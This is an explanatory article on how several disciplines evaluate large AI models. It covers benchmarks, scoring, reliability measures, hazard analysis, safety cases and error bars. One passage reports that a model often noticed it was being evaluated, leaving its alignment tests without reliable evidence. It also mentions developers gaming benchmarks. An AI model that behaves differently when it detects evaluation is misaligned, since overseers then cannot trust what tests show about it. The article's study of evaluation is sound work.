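# How Engineering, Statistics, Psychology, Sociology and Philosophy Contribute to Evaluating Large AI Models

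## What is being evaluated, and why is one discipline not enough?

Evaluating a large AI model means finding out what it can do, how it behaves, how it affects the people who use it, and whether that is acceptable. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists three reasons to evaluate: to decide whether a model suits a particular task, to follow the progress of the field, and to judge and manage risk. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and how they affect society, to inform decisions about their use. Even though it excludes research on the inner workings of models, this definition covers work for engineers, statisticians, psychologists, sociologists and philosophers, who often examine different things.

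### The model, the product and the people who use it

A large AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as a paragraph of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower data and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. A large AI model that works with language is called a large language model (LLM), and the most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called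 frontier models. Developers do not program each of a model's abilities individually. Researchers cannot easily predict which tasks a new model will manage, as CSET points out, so they have to test it.

The public rarely uses a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests, or extra code that lets the model plan and use tools. How people use the system is a third thing to study, because they bring their own purposes, misread answers, and trust the system too much or too little.

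Psychologists mostly treat the model itself as the test taker. Engineers look at the deployed system with its filters and tools, and sociologists look at the system together with the people around it. Statisticians study the scores, regardless of what produced them, and philosophers ask what any of these things ought to do.

The choice of what to evaluate matters a good deal. In ARIA 0.1, a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025) tested chatbot applications with a fixed list of prompts, with people who tried to break the application's rules, and with people who used it for an ordinary purpose. Scores ran up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 2.80 with ordinary users. For an application that discussed television series without giving away the plot, the score rose from 2.29 to 4.29.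 Part of each gap arises because the ordinary-use scores include users' questionnaire answers, while the fixed-prompt scores rest on expert annotators alone. But the annotators' labels alone show shifts in the same directions, from 6.30 to 3.56 and from 2.29 to 3.58. The sizes of these gaps mean little because the fixed lists were very short (eight prompts about meals, three about television). Still, an evaluator with only the fixed lists would have overestimated the risk of ordinary use for the meal-planning application and underestimated it for the television one.

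### From a prompt to a reported number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule that evaluators use to compare models. The items are meant to measure a construct, which is an abstract quality such as reasoning or honesty. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics (the construct). The researcher chooses multiplying three-digit integers (the task), writes 1,000 such problems (the items), and calculates the model's accuracy as the share of exact answers. The researcher could also report the average distance from the right answer, which would give more credit for a near miss than for a wild guess.

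Software runs most of these tests. UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, divides a test into a dataset of items, a "solver" that obtains an answer from the model, and a "scorer" that grades it. One of its examples is HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense in which the model gets the beginning of an everyday scene and has to pick the sensible continuation from four. The program shuffles the options, puts scene and options into a prompt (the text that goes into the model), sends it off, and compares the letter that comes back with the answer key. After the last item it averages the results. If *x* is an item, *f(x)* the model's answer, *y* the correct answer, and *s* a rule that gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, then the score on *n* items is

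score = (1/*n*) × Σ *s*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*).

Evaluators often add a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in such a figure.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) writes the same average in terms of errors and distinguishes it from the expected error, which is the model's average error over endless new items from the same source. To infer the expected error from the test average, an evaluator must assume that the model did not train on the test items, that the items are independent draws from that source, and that there are enough of them. Broader claims, such as claims about "reasoning" in general, need further assumptions that the score cannot supply.

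Many answers do not fit a key. Another test in the Inspect tutorial asks how to store passwords safely, and a good answer can take many forms. Evaluators then use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an open-ended answer, and often hand the grading to an LLM judge, a language model that scores the answers of other models. In that example the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names a different judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to check a judge's grades against human grades on a representative sample. (The network joins nine countries and the European Union.)

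Small decisions during an evaluation change the reported score. If a model solves an item in one of four attempts, it scores 25% when the attempts are averaged, 100% when any success counts, and zero when a majority must succeed. Combining scores across items involves a similar choice. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, considers the best and worst cases alongside the average, and the worst case may be the one that matters when the question is about danger. Evaluators also adjust prompts to bring out what a model can do, and if they do this on the same items they later report, the score is inflated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the rest unseen for the final run.

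The same guide warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards qualities that a machine can easily score and away from the ones they care about. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) also acknowledges that such tests cannot serve every purpose of evaluation.

### How benchmarks spread

Computer buyers used benchmarks before AI researchers did, running the same program on several machines to decide which to buy, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Language researchers of that period judged systems by their demonstrations. One veteran interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, introduced the Common Task Framework for speech recognition and machine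 translation. Every team got the same training data, and the organisers scored every entry on data that no team had seen. Image recognition followed with ImageNet in 2009, and many language tests came after that.

Those benchmarks mostly tested systems built for one job. A large language model can attempt any task that fits into words, so evaluators now test a single model in law, chemistry and programming. Benchmarks go out of date quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers introduce benchmarks, developers raise their models' scores and game the tests, and the benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them.

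### Six approaches to evaluation

Benchmarking is the most common of several ways to evaluate AI. Burden and colleagues collected more than 125 papers, annotated each by its goals, methods and research culture, and sorted them into six approaches.

| Approach | Its question | Disciplines it draws on | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system does better on the same tasks? | AI research | 57% |
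| Safety evals | Can someone get the system to do harm, or will it do harm unprompted? | Security, biology | 10% |
| Construct-oriented | Which underlying abilities explain the answers? | Psychology, cognitive science | 12% |
| Exploratory | Why does the system behave in this way? | AI research, psychology, cognitive science | 14% |
| Real-world impact | What changes when people work with the system? | Social and clinical sciences | 3.2% |
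| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Within what limits can we guarantee its behaviour? | Software verification, control theory | 7.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a few papers count twice. They are only indicative, because Burden and colleagues chose papers for breadth and favoured recent work, and they warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented. However, they also looked for studies that differed from one another, which should have raised the share of rarer kinds, and still found only four papers on real-world impact against 72 on benchmarking.

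Each approach has strengths and limits. A benchmark tests every system under the same conditions, but its results hold only for the items it contains. Safety evals rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to provoke bad behaviour. This finds concrete faults that developers can fix, but it cannot prove that a system has no faults. Construct-oriented researchers start from a theory of some ability and estimate that ability from patterns of answers. Their estimates can carry over better to new tasks, provided that a theory made for human minds also fits a machine. Exploratory researchers start from an odd observation and design experiments to rule out explanations, so they learn a lot, but only about narrow points.

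Researchers study real-world impact through trials with people. In one, human reviewers found a language model's research ideas more novel but less feasible than those of human experts. Such trials are slow, and a newer model may be released before the results are ready. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) offers the firmest assurance, sometimes with formal proof, and has mainly been used for systems such as self-driving cars. But it requires understanding how the system works, and nobody yet understands a frontier model well enough.

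Developers of frontier models already combine benchmarks with safety evals. Burden and colleagues report that other combinations are rare. They do not list philosophy among the disciplines for any of the six approaches, although values clearly enter the tests. In some tests, the graders' preferences or moral views are the only standard for a good answer.

### Shared words with different meanings

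The people behind these approaches use the same words for different things. Developers and regulators run a "capability evaluation" to find out whether a system is safe to release, while a company that wants to buy the system runs one to find out whether it can take over certain tasks. Burden and colleagues point to a similar difference within the EU's AI Act, where one article uses "evaluation" to mean measuring how capable a model is and another uses it to mean identifying risks.

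"Reliability" is more confusing, because both of its meanings come up in the same test. An engineer means system reliability, which is how dependably the system works across repeated runs and changed conditions. A psychologist means test reliability, which is how consistently the test measures, for example whether two graders give the same answer the same mark. A test can be reliable in the psychologist's sense and still show that the system is unreliable in the engineer's sense.

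Even the meaning of TEVV is unsettled. Burden and colleagues reserve the term for work in the tradition of formal verification, while NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) applies it to almost any organised assessment of an AI system. NIST has asked for public comments on the definition.

### Five questions in one sentence

Someone might support the claim "this model is safe" with a test in which evaluators sent the model 1,000 harmful requests and it refused 990.

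The model failed on ten of the thousand requests. An engineer will want to know which ten, whether the failures recur when someone repeats or rewords the request, and whether the filter in the finished product would have caught them. A statistician will ask how sure we are of the 99% success rate, since another thousand requests would have given a somewhat different figure, and the same thousand might have done so on another day.

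In this test, "safe" means refusing, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Psychologists call this concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is named after. A refusal during a test also doesn't guarantee a refusal elsewhere. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that its own tests could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

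The test with 1,000 prompts can't show what happens to people, because it doesn't involve any. Someone who gets a refusal may give up or may find the same information in a library. Someone else may have had a legitimate reason to ask. Only a study of users can show how often each of these happens, and that is work for sociologists and other social scientists.

The remaining question is what risk is acceptable. If users send a million requests of this kind and the rate holds, the model will answer 10,000 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the resulting harms are, who suffers them, what everyone else gains from the model, and whether the people at risk had any say. NIST treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A larger test can improve the estimate of the probability, but it cannot establish how much one person's injury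 should count against another person's convenience. Whoever decided which requests to list as harmful had already made a judgement of that sort.

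## Does the system work dependably, and how does it fail?

A model that refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests fails 1% of the time, but that figure alone is of little use to an engineer. Engineers who work on aircraft or nuclear reactors begin with requirements that specify what the system must do, under which conditions, and what counts as a failure. They test the system under those conditions, study how it could fail, and then have to argue that the whole system is safe enough to use. Strictly defined, system reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Nobody can calculate that probability without defining failure and specifying the conditions.

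Engineers gather their evidence through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks a system against its written requirements, and validation checks that it serves its purpose where people will use it. A booking assistant that answers within two seconds may meet its requirements but fail validation because passengers can't understand its answers. A draft specification from ISO/IEC, the international standards organisations, covers formal methods (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified), simulation and evaluation. NIST chose not to prescribe methods in its outline for a TEVV standard because they are changing too quickly.

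*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends testing under ordinary conditions first, then under conditions where failures are more likely or more severe. Random testing rarely produces the dangerous conditions, so engineers find failures faster by running many more tasks, corrupting inputs, or making tools fail on purpose. When a developer changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool, testers have to retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence no longer applies to it.

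### Why an average hides unreliable behaviour

Suppose models A and B both succeed on 90% of attempts. Model A has a 90% chance of success on every task. Model B always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80% chance on the rest. A user now runs each task eight times and needs all eight runs to succeed. If the runs are independent, the chances are

Model A: 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

Model B: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8⁸ ≈ 58%.

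A third model, C, that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, and it passes all eight runs on 90% of tasks. If one success in eight runs is enough, the order reverses, because A and B almost always succeed at least once while C stays at 90%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that this pattern matters to a company because it can find and work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that move from run to run.

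*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured dependability on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question, then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

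Small differences grow quickly under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try and 29.4 points behind on 16. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of the groups. It would have passed only about 70% if its single-try score of 97.8% had applied equally to every question, so its errors are concentrated on a few questions, and it resembles model C more than model A. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions on which its answers varied.

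About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Letting a model reason for longer helped little with these errors. For Gemini 4 Carbon, longer reasoning raised the strict score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

These figures probably understate everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. They also don't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody asked people to answer the questions 16 times. People working with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

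### Four dimensions of reliability

Many deployed systems are agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reviewed safety practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries. They found that these industries shared four concerns (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety), though under different names, and turned them into twelve measures.

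Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers, changing bookings and paying refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it.

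**Consistency** is whether the system behaves the same way each time it repeats a task under the same conditions. The US aviation regulator requires it of flight-critical software, and the US nuclear regulator sets response times for reactor computers. If *p* is an agent's success rate on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Averaged over tasks, model A above would score 0.64, B 0.68 and C 1. An agent that fails at everything would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Other measures compare the agent's actions and costs from run to run. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

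**Robustness** is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Aviation engineers test sensors under extreme temperatures and vibration, and a car safety standard covers cases where sensors mislead a vehicle even though every part works as designed. An AI agent's robustness score is its accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five times, changed data formats such as dates, and injected faults into 20% of tool calls. Most agents handled the faults and new formats well, but rewording lowered their accuracy more, especially on GAIA. The fault test may have been mild, because most faults in the published procedure clear when the software retries the call. By my arithmetic, about 2% of calls fail permanently.

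**Predictability** is whether users can tell when the system is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could go wrong, and many industrial systems switch to a restricted safe mode when they are uncertain. Here each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. An agent is well calibrated if its ratings match its success rates, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. It discriminates well if it rates its successes higher than its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user decide which answers to check. The overall score, based on the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence, as a fraction, and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA has not.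 On τ-bench, discarding the answers that agents were least sure of helped most models no more than discarding answers at random.

**Safety** has a narrow meaning in this study: how bad the failures are. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues had an LLM judge read the record of each task for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check, and grade the severity at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is

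safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations).

Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score has the same problem, since an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%.

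Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the average of the other three dimensions improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The study tested one agent program on each of these two benchmarks, which is a narrow basis for a general trend, and it does not cover the later GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models. Kelly and colleagues found large recent gains on their easy questions, with the strict score rising from 49.7% to 73.7% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Those questions need a single answer and no tools, so it is unclear whether agents have improved as much.

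### Recovery, oversight and counting failures

Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for systems that act on the world or keep a memory. Recoverability is whether someone can detect, stop and reverse a failure. Engineers measure it by how long the failure takes to detect and repair, and by the share of actions they manage to undo. Governability is whether people can audit and restrict what the system does over time, for example by tracing a decision to its source or deleting a stored record.

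Pan and colleagues also extend the definition of failure to a model's reasoning. They count a correct answer that rests on an invented premise as a failure, and a system that detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the task to a person as a success. They acknowledge that this is hard to measure, because a model may produce a fluent explanation unrelated to how it reached the answer.

Failures can be sorted into four levels to find their causes: a component such as the model or its document search, the loop in which an agent plans and checks its steps, the agent's conduct (such as acting without permission), and the network of agents and people around it. One incident can involve all four. The network level matters when a company uses one model to check another, because models often share weaknesses. In one group of questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same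 variant. Two models that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but shared weaknesses raise that figure.

Estimating a failure rate also requires a record of how much people used the system. Between December 2017 and November 2019, companies testing self-driving cars in California reported each time a car left autonomous mode. Waymo reported 224 such events and Zoox 58, but Waymo drove much further, so its rate was about seven times lower, at 0.083 events per 1,000 miles against 0.593 for Zoox. These events are not crashes, and a car can behave dangerously without leaving autonomous mode. There are collections of AI agent incidents, but no public record pairs them with the number of tasks or tool calls. Pan and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet estimate failure rates in the field from these collections.

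### A hazard analysis, step by step

Testers find the failures they thought to look for. Hazard analysis is a way to look for the others before they happen. An airline's customer-service assistant is a good example because one has already led to a tribunal case. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a funeral, and the airline refused the refund. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay damages.

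The engineers first set the scope of the analysis. Assume that the assistant answers questions about fares, looks up bookings, changes flights and pays refunds, and that its users are passengers, some of them upset or in a hurry. The engineers then list hazards and hazardous events. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definitions from an international standard: a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. An outdated fare page in the assistant's document store is a hazard, and the assistant quoting it to a passenger is the hazardous event.

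For each event, the engineers work backwards to possible causes and forwards to signs and controls:

| Hazardous event | Possible cause | Sign in the records | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger relies on a wrong refund rule | Outdated page, or a rule the model made up | No matching passage in the current rules | Quote the current page or pass the question to staff |
| The airline refunds the wrong amount | Arithmetic error | Refund differs from the fare paid | A separate program calculates the amount |
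| A stranger changes someone's booking | The assistant accepts a booking number as proof of identity | Access without a full identity check | The booking system blocks access until the check is complete |
| The assistant cancels two flights instead of one | It repeats a request after a time-out | Two cancellations within seconds | Ask for confirmation and keep cancellations reversible |

The next step is to estimate the risk by combining the probability of a failure with its severity. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, 2% of them are about refund rules, and it gets 1% of those wrong. It then misleads 20 passengers a month. If each loses $400, the monthly harm is $8,000.

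Engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce it. An assistant that has no power to pay refunds can't pay a wrong one, but the airline then needs more staff. If eliminating a hazard costs too much, engineers add controls that reduce the probability or severity of harm. If passing unclear questions to staff prevents nine errors in ten, two passengers a month are still misled. British safety regulation requires companies to keep reducing this residual risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone at the airline must then accept the remaining risk, which is a value judgement, and record it in a hazard log. The log stays open because a new model or fare policy can introduce causes that nobody had listed.

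### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it later spread to other industries, including military aviation and healthcare.

For the airline assistant, one claim might be that it will mislead no more than two passengers a month about refund rules. The evidence could include the design documents, a test with 5,000 questions, and a monthly check of real conversations. Neither the design nor a test score proves the claim, so whoever makes it has to explain why the evidence supports it. They might argue that the assistant can quote only current pages, that the test questions came from real passengers, and that staff would notice within a month if passengers began asking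 about something new. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking who keeps the pages current.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that this work uses the name but leaves out much of the method. They mainly object that developers mostly wait until a model is ready for release, then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and testing is one step among many. A proper safety case would begin before training, with decisions such as which data to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the model.

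They also criticise the structure of some published examples. One offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument linking the evidence to the claim. They also question which harms count, since one influential proposal considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves it unclear whether a model with badly specified goals is a hazard before it reaches that threshold. They worry more broadly about "paper safety", where a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made.

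The complaint about timing is fair, and some developers' researchers have begun to discuss training decisions. But the comparison with engines has a weakness, because developers can't yet predict how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour in the way that engineers can calculate how a change in a turbine blade will affect its strength. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to struggle with such systems. A record of careful decisions would help a reviewer find gaps, but much of the evidence that those decisions worked would still have to come from tests.

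### Systems without a specification

The airline example depends on knowing what the assistant is for, but a general-purpose model has no such specification. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the strict definition of reliability needs a clear notion of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that AI agents have none of these. They offer their twelve measures as a first step towards defining them. People ask the same model for a poem, a tax calculation and advice about a rash. A wrong sum is a failure, but it is hard to say when a poem has failed. Consistency can also be unwelcome, since someone who wants ideas for a story would be disappointed to get the same ones every time.

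The reliability a system needs also depends on its use. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be good enough for coding if a programmer reviews its work, but not for paying refunds unattended. A company that builds a product on a general model can write down the product's purpose, its users and the failures that matter, and apply most of the methods above. The model's developer, who sells the same model to thousands of such companies, can test some uses and forbid others, but cannot list every use.

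## How much can a score be trusted?

A company is choosing between two models, A and B, and gives both the same test of 198 questions. A answers 158 correctly, about 80%, and B answers 150, about 76%. If A costs more, the company will want to know whether A's lead of eight questions reflects a real difference or luck. Statisticians help by defining exactly what a score is meant to estimate and working out how far off the estimate is likely to be.

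Benchmark builders often skip both steps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare. Much of the current advice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), in which Miller, an Anthropic researcher, applied standard methods from other experimental sciences to AI tests.

### The standard error of a score

Miller assumes that the questions in a test are a random draw from an endless population of similar ones, which is the assumption Freiesleben and Zezulka describe. The model's true score is its average over that population. A different set of 198 questions would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation.

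It takes three steps to calculate. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the true score is *p*, the variance of a single answer (its average squared distance from *p*) is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for a model that scores 80%. If the answers are independent, averaging *n* of them divides the variance by *n*. The square root turns the result back into the units of the score:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

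Model A: √(0.80 × 0.20/198) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

Model B: √(0.76 × 0.24/198) ≈ 3.0 percentage points.

To halve the standard error, the company would need four times as many questions.

According to the central limit theorem, averages of many independent answers follow a bell curve, so about 95% of intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contain the true score. Such an interval is called a 95% confidence interval. For model A, it runs from 74% to 86%.

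The theorem needs a reasonably large test. If a model gets 20 out of 20, this formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty about its true score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that at 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays accurate near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian equivalent. For 20 out of 20, both give a range from about 84% to 100%. The choice of interval hardly matters for model A on 198 questions, but it does when failures are rare. For the model that refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 5,000 to 18,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

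### Questions that come in groups

Many tests include several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so the answers aren't independent and the simple formula underestimates the score's standard error.

Imagine that the 198 questions consist of 66 passages with three questions each. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would contain only 66 independent pieces of information, and model A's standard error would be 4.9 points. If the answers within a passage were unrelated, it would stay at 2.8. The clustered standard error finds the right place between these extremes. For every pair of questions about the same passage, it multiplies the two answers' distances from the average score, then adds the products to the variance:

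clustered SE² = simple SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two different questions in the same group, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When a model tends to do well or badly on a whole passage, most products are positive and the error grows.

Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the simple error was 0.44 points and the clustered one 1.34, over three times as large. On MGSM, which asks 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, clustering raised the error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the error only from 0.46 to 0.51. An evaluator can't tell from the number of questions alone how much grouping matters.

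### Asking the same question again

Because a model's answers can change from run to run, the variance of its score has two parts, one from differences between questions and one from differences between runs. If the model answers each question *K* times and the evaluator averages the results, only the second part shrinks:

SE² = (variance between questions + variance between runs/*K*)/*n*.

If a quarter of model A's variance of 0.16 comes from differences between runs, running each question ten times reduces its standard error from 2.8 to 2.5 points, and further runs reduce it very little. Repeated runs help more when a model is less consistent. In one of Miller's examples, two thirds of the variance comes from differences between runs, and running each of 198 questions ten times reduces the smallest difference that a comparison can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

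Counting ten runs on 198 questions as 1,980 independent answers would give model A a standard error of 0.9 points, which is too small because the test still contains only 198 questions.

Some evaluators instead set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. On a true-or-false question, a model that picks the right answer 60% of the time would now always pick it, and one that picks it 40% of the time never would. This can change the average score. If a model's chances of being right are spread evenly across questions between one third and 100%, its average score rises from 67% to 75%, although the model itself is the same.

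### Comparing two models

The simplest way to judge A's lead is to combine the two standard errors:

√(2.8² + 3.0²) ≈ 4.2 points.

The lead of four points is smaller than its own standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +12. But this calculation would also suit two models that took different tests. A and B answered the same questions, and models tend to find the same questions hard. If the test happened to contain many hard questions, both scores fell, and the difference between them changed less. A paired comparison takes account of this through the correlation *r* between the two models' scores:

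paired SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B.

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.9 points. The following results would produce roughly that correlation:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 137 | 21 |
| **A wrong** | 13 | 27 |

The models did equally well on 164 questions, so only the other 34 can show which is better. A won 21 of those and B won 13. Thirty-four tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. The interval for A's lead now runs from about −2 to +10 points. It still includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. A lead of nine points would also fit the data, so this result does not mean the models are equally good.

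A larger test could settle the matter. Evaluators usually want a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it exists, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The standard formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference on one question)/(difference to detect)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. For A and B, the variance of the difference is about 0.172, so detecting four points takes about 840 questions, or twice as many without pairing. With only 198 questions, a true lead of four points has about a 27% chance of reaching significance. The company could have calculated this before paying for the test. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, warns that even with a few thousand questions, a two-point gap is often within the noise.

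Ranking 22 models by comparing every pair takes 231 tests. If all the models were equally good, a 5% false-alarm rate per test would still produce 11 or 12 significant differences on average, so evaluators need a stricter threshold for each test.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

So far the target has been a wider population of questions, but someone might only want to know which model does better on these particular 198. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the fixed set of benchmark questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to them "generalized accuracy".

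The estimates are often nearly the same, but their error bars differ. Anyone who repeats the benchmark will use the same questions, so differences between questions add no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy. Only differences between runs do. Generalized accuracy has both sources of uncertainty. If a quarter of each model's variance comes from differences between runs, the standard errors of A's lead over B are:

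| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| No limit | 0 | 2.1 points |

If A still leads by four points after ten runs, it is clearly better on this test. It is uncertain whether A is better on similar questions, because its lead is less than twice the standard error of 2.2. NIST notes that the same thing can happen with real models, and that evaluators who use the simple formula for benchmark accuracy get intervals that are too wide. Running the questions again can fix that, but a better estimate of generalized accuracy eventually requires new questions.

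### How mixed models work

Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. (These are statistical models, not AI models.) In a simple version, every AI model has an ability *a*, every question has a difficulty *d*, and the probability *p* of a right answer follows from

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*.

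An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (0) and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 3. The logarithm keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. The statistical model is called mixed because it treats the abilities as fixed unknown numbers and the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. A computer finds the abilities and the width of the curve that best explain all the right and wrong answers. Averaging *p* over the curve then gives an estimate of generalized accuracy. Psychologists use closely related formulas in item response theory.

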